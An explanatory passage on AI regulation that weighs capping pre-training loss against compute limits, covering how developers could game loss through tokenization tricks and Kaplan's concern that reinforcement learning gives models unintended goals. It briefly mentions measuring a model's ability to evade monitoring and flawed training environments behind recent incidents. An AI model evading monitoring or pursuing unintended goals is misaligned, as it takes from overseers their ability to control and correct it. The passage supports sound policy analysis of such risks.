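GPT-4.5 has a better loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet their scores differ by 22 points. The compute total used in law would at least have included the reinforcement learning that helped produce this gap. Loss alone could therefore be a worse way than compute to decide which models a law covers.

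Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be very capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite and it would satisfy any limit. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler ones, such as an unusual way of splitting text into tokens, could be hard to tell from honest research choices.

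Such choices already make companies hard to compare. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that different tokens and training data produce different scores. Anthropic and OpenAI also measured loss on their own private data, so a loss of 0.24 at one and 0.88 at the other doesn't show which has the better model. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. It would have to stay secret, since a developer could otherwise train on it.

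The third objection concerns safety. If a law or agreement limited only pre-training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give models unintended goals. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网.

Larsen and colleagues accept that a limit on loss would be incomplete but still favour one, because companies could add limits on other training later. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better methods that went unused while the limit was in force. If a company then broke the agreement, or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump.

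Kaplan would measure three other things alongside loss: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. An index like Epoch's could measure the first, but measuring the other two depends on tests and records inside the companies. According to Faisal, Kaplan therefore wants outside auditors to work within the laboratories, where they could check figures for models that the public can't use.
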